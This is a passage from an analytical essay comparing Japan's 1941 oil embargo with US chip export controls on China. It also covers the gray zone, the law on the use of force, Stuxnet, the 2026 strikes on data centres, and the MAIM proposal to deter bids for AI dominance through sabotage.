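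A government may also fear losing its hold over others. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, suggests that this fear contributed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Huge gas deposits discovered in eastern Ukraine in 2010 could have allowed the country to stop buying Russian gas and sell its own to Europe. He treats this economic fear as a reinforcing cause, alongside President Putin's fear of NATO and wish to rebuild an empire. China's leverage from minerals could shrink in a similar way.

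### Forty cases and their critics

Copeland tried to cover every important crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991, along with the endings of some long rivalries. He sorted them into 40 periods, each with its own main event, set of countries and region. He then read documents and histories to learn what leaders had been thinking.

Economic dependence played a moderate or strong part in 30 of the 40 periods. Trade expectations theory explained events at least partly in 65 percent of all the periods, or 87 percent of those 30. The realist theory did so in 28 percent of all the periods, and the liberal theory in 7 percent. A period could count for more than one theory.

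Benjamin Fordham criticized Copeland for never defining a great power. Copeland counts China as one in the Opium War of 1839 but not in the Korean War. He also divides the Cold War into 11 periods but counts the Napoleonic Wars as only one, so his percentages depend partly on how he divided history into periods.

Fordham also objected that nearly all the periods Copeland studied contain a crisis or a war. Copeland left out, for example, the relationship between Britain and the United States, which traded and stayed at peace after settling a dispute over Venezuela in the 1890s. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, argue that this biases the test against the liberal theory, because the theory holds that trade tends to keep disputes from becoming serious, and the disputes that stayed minor are mostly left out.

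Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, doubts that lost trade often matters enough to lead to war. He found that since the Second World War, fewer than 4 percent of pairs of countries have traded so much that losing all of that trade would greatly change the cost of a war. He also asks where leaders' beliefs about future trade come from, since the theory depends on them.

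Copeland's count is good evidence that leaders in a crisis often worry about future trade, but it cannot show how often such worries lead to war, because it mostly leaves out the times when leaders worried and nothing happened.

### Japan's oil

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. CIMSEC, a maritime security forum, reports that Japan's oil consumption rose from about 21 million barrels in 1931 to over 32 million in 1941. The army had few vehicles, but the navy needed large reserves.

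The United States restricted Japan's supplies in stages, as the historian Nick Mulder explains in ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*. In 1938, the year after Japan went to war in China, President Roosevelt asked American companies to stop certain sales to Japan, because a formal arms ban under the neutrality laws would have applied to China too. In January 1940 the United States let its commercial treaty with Japan lapse. Later that year it restricted aviation fuel and scrap metal, as Japan moved into northern Indochina and allied itself with Germany.

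On 24 July 1941 Japanese forces began to occupy southern Indochina, which put them within reach of British Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, so Japan needed American permission to pay for oil.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop the oil completely. He had resisted cabinet members who wanted harsher measures, according to the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine. Mulder says that while Roosevelt was away meeting Churchill in August, the officials Dean Acheson and Henry Morgenthau tightened the freeze on their own initiative. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from just after the First World War. Roosevelt left the embargo in place when he returned from the meeting.

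Britain and the Dutch joined the embargo. Japan had been negotiating for as much as 60 percent of the East Indies' oil, which Mulder thinks would have met its basic needs, but it asked for too much and got no deal. Japan's plants for turning coal into oil produced far less than it needed.

On 31 July Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan had enough oil for two years, or 18 months if it went to war. Each month of waiting therefore used up about 4 percent of the stock and brought the navy closer to being unable to fight. In Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland estimates that the restrictions were causing Japan to decline by about 20 percent a year.

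Japan tried three times to restore trade through diplomacy. But the United States wanted Japan to leave both Indochina and China, which *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes as a demand to give up its empire. In late November Japanese leaders concluded that Roosevelt would not relent, and on 7 December they attacked.

Japan's leaders knew that American industry was about ten times as large as their own, and Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had warned that a long war would exhaust Japan. They hoped that the Americans would tire of fighting their way across the Pacific island by island.

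### Had the war in China already set the course?

Record argues that Japanese aggression in East Asia was the root cause of the war with the United States and that the embargo only triggered it. The United States would not have cut off the oil if Japan had not been conquering its neighbours. Mulder describes Japan as caught in a war in China that it could not win, with commanders who kept asking for one more push. By the spring of 1941 the United States was also supplying China, so Japanese leaders could see it as already taking part in that war.

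The dates support this view. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japanese leaders decided to advance south "no matter what obstacles may be encountered". Monteiro and Debs quote the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, as saying that the possibility of war with Britain and America would not deter them. Japan was therefore willing to risk war before it lost its oil, though its later diplomacy suggests it still hoped to avoid fighting.

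Lifting the American oil embargo might not have brought peace. Shea points out that if Japan had got its oil back, it would probably have attacked the Soviet Union, and the United States might then have mobilised against Japan. Copeland agrees that Japan was determined to attack somewhere, and claims only to explain why it fought the United States. He argues that Roosevelt kept the embargo partly to stop Japan from attacking the Soviet Union during the German invasion.

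Fordham adds that Japanese politics had selected leaders who would not compromise, partly through assassinations. Other leaders might have accepted the American terms.

The embargo therefore probably determined when Japan attacked and whom it fought. But Japan was already at war, so its case is much weaker evidence that an embargo can drive a country at peace to war.

The United States had used oil restrictions more successfully in 1940, when it wanted to keep Spain from joining Germany. According to Mulder, it had to hold up only two tankers in Houston and lifted the restrictions after a few weeks. Spain was exhausted by civil war, had no oil fields nearby to seize, and only had to stay neutral. Mulder thinks this success made American officials too confident about Japan.

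### Why a rising state might fight

Japan's economy grew from 15 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940. Under the standard theory of preventive war, a rising state should prefer to wait, yet Japan attacked the United States in 1941. Monteiro and Debs attribute the attack to a different commitment problem, in which the stronger state cannot credibly promise not to use its economic power to hold the weaker one back. The weaker state therefore has less reason to invest.

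Suppose a country's output is the square root of 40 times what it invests. If it keeps everything it produces, it does best to invest 10, which yields 20 and a net gain of 10. If a stronger country can take 70 percent of the output, the weaker country does best to invest only 0.9. Output falls to 6, leaving the two countries a combined net gain of 5.1.

Peace then wastes 4.9. If a war would cost the two sides 4 in total and let the winner invest freely, no peaceful division could satisfy both. But if the stronger country could take only 60 percent, the weaker one would invest 1.6 and peace would waste only 3.6, so a deal would be possible. Monteiro and Debs conclude that the danger is greatest when the weaker state has few supplies of its own and international rules do little to restrain the stronger one.

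Their theory explains why a dependent state should expect worse treatment later, which Copeland's theory assumes. But many weak countries depend on stronger ones without attacking them, so their theory can explain war only when the dependent state would lose an unusually large amount from peace or unusually little from war.

### What do the statistics show?

A statistical analysis published in 2018 examined how sanctions and militarised conflicts between states affected each other from 1945 to 2001. It found that each made the other more likely. It estimated the two effects together because estimating either alone could be misleading.

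The finding is evidence against the idea that sanctions simply replace force. But governments tend to impose sanctions in disputes that are already dangerous, and analysts cannot fully measure that prior danger. Few of the cases involve two great powers, so the average effect is weak evidence about the United States and China.

Studies of trade have similar problems. Morelli and Sonno note that John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that trade reduces conflict, while Katherine Barbieri found that it does not. Oneal and Russett measured economic dependence by comparing trade with the size of each economy, while Barbieri used each partner's share of a country's total trade.

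Morelli and Sonno's own measure is the share of two countries' combined imports that they buy from each other. If each imports 100 and buys 20 of it from the other, the measure is 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2. They found that greater dependence makes conflict less likely, though the effect weakens with distance. By this measure, restricting trade makes war somewhat more likely, and the increase is larger for neighbours than for countries separated by an ocean.

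The timing of sanctions matters too. In Mayer and colleagues' model, Ukraine's turn away from Russian trade raised the chance of war by more than five percentage points. If Western governments had credibly threatened in 2021 to respond to an invasion with the sanctions Russia faced in 2024, that chance would have fallen back to its pre-2014 level.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a zero chance of war in 1995. The reasoning behind them is more persuasive. Threatening to cut off trade if a country attacks gives it a reason not to attack, but once trade has been cut off, the country has less to lose by attacking. The threat must also be believable. Copeland thinks Putin doubted that Europe would react strongly, because Europe had kept buying Russian gas after Russia seized Crimea.

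### Could chip controls lead China to attack Taiwan?

In August 2022 Copeland warned that Taiwan's chips could become for China what oil had been for Japan. China got more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips from the island. If Chinese leaders believed Washington would cut off that supply, they might take Taiwan before their economy declined. He advised the United States to reassure China that it could keep buying Taiwanese chips, even if it could not have the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines.

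Six weeks later the United States did part of what he had warned against when it barred Taiwanese factories from making the most powerful AI chips for China. China has not attacked in the four years since, so losing access to the best chips was not enough to start a war. The theory could still be right, because China could buy most other Taiwanese chips and had reason to expect that to continue.

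Copeland himself now supports some restrictions. In the Bloomberg interview, he called an attack on Taiwan very unlikely because sanctions and disrupted trade would set China back badly. He said China still bought 70 to 75 percent of its semiconductors abroad. Andrew Latham is more worried, arguing in 19FortyFive's *The U.S.-China War of 2025 Could Begin over Trade and Tariffs* that slowly choking off China's technology could be as provocative as a blockade, although he does not think war is likely in the near term.

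A shortage of chips gives China a strong motive to seize Taiwan only if it could use the island's chip factories afterwards. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) explains why it probably could not. TSMC needs American design software, Japanese chemicals and machines from ASML, which in turn need German lasers and optics. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Japan, by contrast, captured oil fields in 1942 and was able to pump oil from them, though American submarines later sank many of the tankers carrying it home.

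Pham and Scholten see a different danger, that export controls could weaken China's reason to avoid a war over Taiwan. China now depends on chip factories there that a war would destroy. Controls push it to make its own chips, and the more it succeeds, the less it would lose in a war. American efforts to move chipmaking home could also make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan. Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls with clear conditions for removal, and new factories spread among allies.

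The controls may already mean that China would lose fewer AI chips in a war over Taiwan. Taiwan's factories make the best AI chips for American companies but cannot freely make them for Chinese ones. If a war stopped production, the United States would lose more of its AI chip supply than China would.

This effect is probably real but small. Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency before 2022, and Pham and Scholten cite estimates that China will not have a working version of ASML's most advanced type of machine before 2030. Chips are also only part of what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Copeland puts China's exports and imports at 38 percent of its economy, and a war could disrupt much of that trade even if China made its own chips. Pham and Scholten concede that a government expecting war soon might reasonably prefer a technological lead now to deterrence later.

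The controls may also matter little compared with politics. Beijing claimed Taiwan in 1949, decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and has claimed it ever since. China held large military exercises around the island after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited in August 2022, and again after Taiwan inaugurated a new president in May 2024. After the chip controls of October 2022, China complained to the World Trade Organization. When it punished Taiwan economically over Pelosi's visit, it restricted mostly farm goods and no chips.

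China's military exercises are better evidence of what angers Beijing than of what would lead it to invade. Still, the record so far suggests that Taiwan's political status matters much more to Beijing than chip controls do, and that China's need for chips has restrained it. A threat to cut off China's entire supply of Taiwanese chips would be much more dangerous than the present controls.

### How far does the comparison with 1941 hold?

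| | Japan in 1941 | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who restricts supplies | The United States, Britain and the Netherlands | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and others |
| Speed of harm | Oil for 18 to 24 months | Existing chips keep working, and the harm builds over years |
| Substitutes | Too little oil from coal | Weaker Chinese chips, plus smuggled and rented foreign ones |
| What conquest would provide | Working oil fields | Factories that probably could not run |
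| Domestic economy | Less than a quarter the size of America's | The second largest in the world |
| Nuclear weapons | None on either side | Both sides have them |

The comparison between Japan and China is strongest on the fear of encirclement. Mulder notes that the Netherlands is again part of an American-led embargo, but Japan now helps impose it and China is the target. Chinese leaders also have to guess how far the United States will go. American officials made the freeze on Japanese assets harsher than the president may have intended, and the remote access rule of November 2026 raised similar doubts about who was directing American policy.

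The difference in speed matters more. Japan's oil stock shrank every month, so waiting weakened its position. China's stock of AI chips is growing, and its chipmakers are learning to make better ones. China may still fall further behind the United States, but it does not face a date when its navy will run out of fuel, and it has a reason to wait if it expects its own chips to improve.

China can also sell more to its own people if exports fall, and its control of minerals lets it retaliate without using force. Japan had no comparable way to make the United States reconsider. But China's size alone does not solve some shortages, such as that of the most advanced lithography machines.

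Nuclear weapons make the greatest difference. Japanese leaders could imagine a limited war that ended in a negotiated peace, whereas a war between the United States and China could destroy both countries. In Copeland's example, even a country certain to lose its trade would not fight if war would leave it with less than the 85 it would have after the cut-off.

Rapid progress in AI could make the comparison closer. If a chip shortage put China decisively behind within months, it would have less time to find substitutes. And if its leaders thought American AI would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have less reason to believe waiting was safe.

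## Where does coercion end and war begin?

China has answered American chip controls with complaints and its own controls on minerals, but it might answer a missile strike on a Chinese data centre with war. Sabotage, cyberattacks and blockades fall between chip controls and missile strikes. Governments do not always fight when a rival crosses the threshold set by international law, and they sometimes fight when nobody has crossed it. Japan, for example, attacked Pearl Harbor after an American oil freeze that involved no force.

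### Limits that both sides can see

Strategists use the term "gray zone" for coercive action that a state deliberately keeps below the level that would bring a military response. Mazarr (2015), in *Mastering the Gray Zone*, described campaigns that avoid open conventional fighting and move gradually towards their goals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) adds to the definition that the state uses unconventional tools and wants to change the international order without destroying it. China's expansion in the South China Sea is a standard example, since no single reef seemed worth a war.

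Chip controls fit this definition only partly. They are coercive and have tightened in steps, but Washington publishes them as trade rules and uses them to preserve its position, not to revise the international order. War on the Rocks' *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (2015) calls the term "gray zone" hopelessly muddled because people have applied it to everyone from the Islamic State to Vladimir Putin. The label also does not help a government predict whether its rival will tolerate an action.

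In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies can limit a fight without negotiating (Schelling, 1980). If two parachutists land apart with no radio and identical maps that show a single bridge, both will probably go there, because each expects the other to pick it. Enemies find limits in a similar way. In the Korean War, American forces mostly stayed south of the Yalu River, and nobody used nuclear weapons. "No gas" works as a limit in war, but "a little gas" does not, because the two sides would have to work out how much, where and against whom.

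Both governments could recognise a limit of no strikes on the other's soil, because each would notice an explosion on its own territory, but they could not recognise a limit that allowed only enough sabotage to delay a training run. The performance thresholds in the US chip controls are precise but arbitrary, and Washington has moved them before, so China cannot tell from them where the restrictions will stop.

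### What the law forbids

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". At the conference that drafted the Charter in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the ban to economic measures, but the other delegations rejected the idea.

The International Court of Justice dealt with both articles in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut sugar imports from the country by 90 percent and finally banned all trade with it. It had also mined Nicaraguan harbours and armed rebels. The Court found that the mining and the arming of the rebels were illegal uses of force. It found that the economic measures did not break even the weaker customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although the trade embargo did breach a 1956 commercial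 treaty.

The judges also distinguished armed attacks from less serious uses of force by their scale and effects. Supplying weapons to rebels can be an illegal use of force without being an armed attack. Only an armed attack gives the victim the right to use force in self-defence. The United States rejects this distinction and claims that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

By the Court's standard, neither the chip controls nor China's mineral controls come close to the use of force. But a ruling can do little against a great power. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance.

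### The tools in order

The tools differ in how much they break, how easily the victim can identify who used them and whether the user can undo the effects:

| Tool | Physical damage | Does the victim know who did it? | Can the user undo it? | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | None | Yes | Yes, apart from lost time | CoCom, 1950–1994 |
| Mineral bans | None, though factories may stop | Usually | Yes | China's near-ban of December 2024 |
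| Espionage | Usually none | Often not | No, because copies remain | Soviet atomic spying |
| Covert sabotage | Limited | Not at first | No, but the victim can replace equipment | Stuxnet, about 2009 |
| Open cyberattack | None to severe | Yes | Sometimes | American attack on a Russian propaganda company, 2018 |
| Blockade | None if ships obey | Yes | Yes, by recalling the fleet | Cuba, 1962 |
| Strikes on data centres | Severe | Usually | No | The Gulf and Tehran, March 2026 |

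Governments seldom admit to cyberattacks, so open ones have few precedents outside war. In early 2019, newspapers reported a U.S. cyberattack on a Russian company, but President Trump was the first to confirm it officially, in 2020. A blockade can be bloodless, but a 1974 UN General Assembly resolution lists it as an act of aggression. President Kennedy called his blockade of Cuba a "quarantine" to avoid the implication of war.

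The order reflects how close each tool comes to open armed force, not how much harm it does. In the running example, the rival fights only if the strong controls do it more than 3 units of harm. By that threshold, it would fight over a lawful embargo that did 3.5 units but not over illegal sabotage that did 0.5. A government may still respond to a small illegal act if it fears that ignoring it would invite more.

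### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to enrich it, at Iran's Natanz plant. It took over their controllers and made the centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

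Stuxnet is hard to classify because the worm broke machines, as a bomb would have, but killed nobody, and the damage looked at first like equipment failure. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyberwarfare, reports that its legal experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

Iran did not treat the Stuxnet cyberattack as an act of war. It did not respond with military force, but replaced the damaged centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. American prosecutors later accused Iranian hackers of attacking the websites of dozens of American banks, which some officials saw as revenge.

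Stuxnet is also one of the clearest attempts to substitute sabotage for a preventive attack. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials wanted the worm partly to persuade Israel that bombing Iran was unnecessary. Israel held off for many years, but American pressure and the 2015 nuclear agreement are also possible reasons. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

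Iran's restraint may not be a good guide to China's. Iran had no nuclear weapons and strong reasons to avoid a war with the United States. China could retaliate against American data centres, and its leaders might worry more than Iran's about looking weak. But a saboteur could hide an attack on AI well, because long training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and a few corrupted calculations might look like another bug.

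### Do people see cyberattacks as less serious?

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people's willingness to escalate depends on the means of an attack as well as the damage it does. They asked Americans to respond to hypothetical attacks on the United States, varying the means while keeping the damage the same. Respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider compare this threshold to a firebreak, a cleared strip that stops a forest fire from spreading.

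There is similar evidence from games whose players had more expertise. Schneider studied six war games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched offensive cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction.

The firebreak has limits. In a later experiment by Ryan Shandler and colleagues, people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched simulated news reports of cyberterrorism, and only reports of deadly attacks produced strong support for retaliation. A cyberattack on an AI company that also cut power to a hospital might therefore lose whatever protection from retaliation the firebreak gave it.

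Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer then ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team could hack its rival's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that could hack the rival's systems were the greater danger, because overconfidence in that ability encouraged them to attack the rival's forces more aggressively.

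These results make cyber sabotage look safer than bombing, at least when nobody dies and nuclear forces are not involved. But survey respondents and players do not suffer the consequences of being wrong, and none of the experiments tested how Chinese leaders would react to losing their best AI project.

### The first strikes on data centres

Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres at the beginning of March 2026, days after the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

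American and Israeli forces soon did the same, bombing at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Georgia Tech adds that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March, and that Iranian state media later named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other companies as targets.

The attacks showed that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. They are too large to hide, and Amazon's guards and fences could not stop a drone. The water used to put out the fires caused further damage. After further strikes in Bahrain, Amazon expected full repairs to take months, according to the digital rights group SMEX. Yet the disruption stayed local. An IT professor quoted by the Associated Press said that other sites can usually take over when one data centre is lost, but losing several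 in one area could leave too little capacity.

Training a leading AI model may be easier to interrupt than an ordinary cloud service, because it requires thousands of linked chips at once. But the developer can store copies of the unfinished model elsewhere and resume training when it finds enough chips.

These strikes are poor evidence about whether bombing a data centre would start a war, because Iran was already in one. They did widen it, since the bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain, as Just Security points out, began an armed conflict between Iran and those two states. UNIDIR warns that an attacker might target data centres in neutral countries because cloud companies spread their work across borders. Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, so an attack meant to stop a Chinese project could hit a country with no part in the rivalry.

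During a war, a data centre can be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. That rule does not permit a state to start a war. The closer precedent for a peacetime strike is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, which the Security Council unanimously condemned. Iraq, then at war with Iran, did not respond by going to war with Israel. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 but said nothing about it in public for over ten years, and Syria denied having had a reactor. Silence and denial let both governments avoid a larger fight, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

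### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence plan of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats to sabotage any bid for sole dominance in AI. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally to physical strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the situation between AI powers. They propose that these powers make it more stable by agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and inspecting each other's projects.

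MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence, except that a state threatens to act before its rival finishes its AI project rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the campaign against Iran's nuclear program.

One critic, Michael Mazarr, who wrote the gray-zone study, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM would leave both sides watching for an ambiguous moment of danger and strongly tempted to strike, because each would fear that a rival who reached superintelligence first could block any later attack.

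Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pressure to strike early comes from superintelligence itself, and that states without agreed rules would face that pressure anyway. They suggest using "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors without human help, as a trigger. They expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Delaney also thinks China would probably notice a takeoff lasting months to years, but he warns that a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could take China by surprise.

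They add that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The comparison with a national blackout is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice a blackout, while AI research could become fully automatic by small steps inside a company, with no event that outsiders could recognise. By Schelling's test, recursion is a poor limit unless inspectors can see it. MAIM would therefore depend heavily on inspections, but a state that feared sabotage might not want to show its rival where the weak points were.

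Whether the objection about targets holds depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a state could interrupt one giant training run, since the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily. But Mazarr is right that destroying a country's ability to try again would take a much larger campaign.

A related objection is that sabotage may not punish a state enough to deter it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it has little to lose by trying. Whether the state is deterred depends on how much worse off a failed bid would leave it. Suppose it gets 5 by holding back and 7 if its bid for dominance succeeds. If sabotage only wastes effort worth 0.5, a failed bid leaves it with 4.5, and it will try whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 20 percent.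 If its rivals also bomb data centres and power stations, a failed bid might leave it with 3, and it will try only if that chance is above 50 percent. Mild sabotage must therefore be more than 80 percent reliable to deter this state. The harsher attacks need to be only more than 50 percent reliable, but they are also more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a determined rival, because early, limited sabotage would slow the rival's project and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival continued anyway, other states would learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable case for small steps, but it assumes the rival knows it was sabotaged. Sabotage that looks like a software fault is safer for the saboteur but doesn't warn the rival.

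They also argue that a bid for total dominance can itself be an act of war, so disrupting it would be self-defence. Current law gives this argument little support, because developing software at home is not a use of force against anyone. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. But such a change would also give each government an excuse to attack a rival whose progress it merely disliked.

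The two camps draw opposite conclusions about protecting data centres. Under MAIM, heavy protection is dangerous because it removes the check on a bid for dominance. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, hide and defend its AI systems so that nobody gains by attacking first, and to exchange promises with China not to attack each other's progress. His plan works best if superintelligence arrives unevenly and over years, as he expects. If one side could gain a decisive advantage within months, protection would leave the other side with fewer options short of a large war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, fall between the two camps because they prefer cooperation but allow that carefully designed deterrence might help.

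### Rehearsing an intervention

Jacob Stokes's CNAS report of 27 August 2026 brought these ideas closer to American policy by calling for an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages on physical infiltration, cyberattack and bombing. One passage suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". This fits the survey experiments but rests on the same uncertain assumption about Chinese leaders.

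The proposal calls only for rehearsing an attack, and CNAS also recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. Stokes said at an event the following week that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Officials who had to specify this intelligence in advance might find that nothing they could realistically collect would be enough.

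RAND already runs similar exercises, the Day After AGI games, in which participants play senior American officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one series, in which a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion.

A government exercise about stopping China would be riskier than a think tank's game. In November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in its Able Archer exercise, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Chinese officials who learned of an American rehearsal might hide their projects or prepare to strike first in a crisis.

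### How a substitute could cross the line

States put up with spying, but a victim may be unable to tell a spy from a saboteur. The political scientist Ben Buchanan has pointed out that hackers need much the same access for spying as for sabotage. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese hackers had got into the networks of American utilities and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years, so that they could disrupt them in a future crisis. An intruder in a data centre's cooling system might only want to learn how many chips the building holds, but the owner's government could reasonably conclude that somebody was preparing to shut the data centre down. During a crisis over Taiwan, that government might also suspect that an attack on its armed forces would follow.

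Sabotage can also spread. Stuxnet reached tens of thousands of computers outside its target, though it damaged few of them because it was designed to act only on a particular arrangement of equipment. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, was much less selective and spread through ordinary business networks, causing about $10 billion of damage worldwide by a White House estimate. The victims' governments responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges, but the attack had not caused mass deaths. Data centres share software, power grids and customers with hospitals, banks and armed forces, so an attack on an AI project could do the kind of harm that brings demands for retaliation.

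Export controls could turn into a use of force if a navy began to enforce them. In 1993 the United States suspected the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks until China accepted an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. Neither side fired a shot, but China remembered the episode as a humiliation, and its navy is far stronger now.

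AI chips are small and valuable and usually travel by air, so warships would intercept few of them. The danger of a clash would be greater in a broad embargo, or if China used its coast guard to inspect cargo leaving Taiwan. Beijing could describe the inspections as customs enforcement on its own territory, while Washington could call them a blockade. If a captain refused to stop, or a cargo plane ignored an order to turn back, one of the two governments would have to give way or use force.
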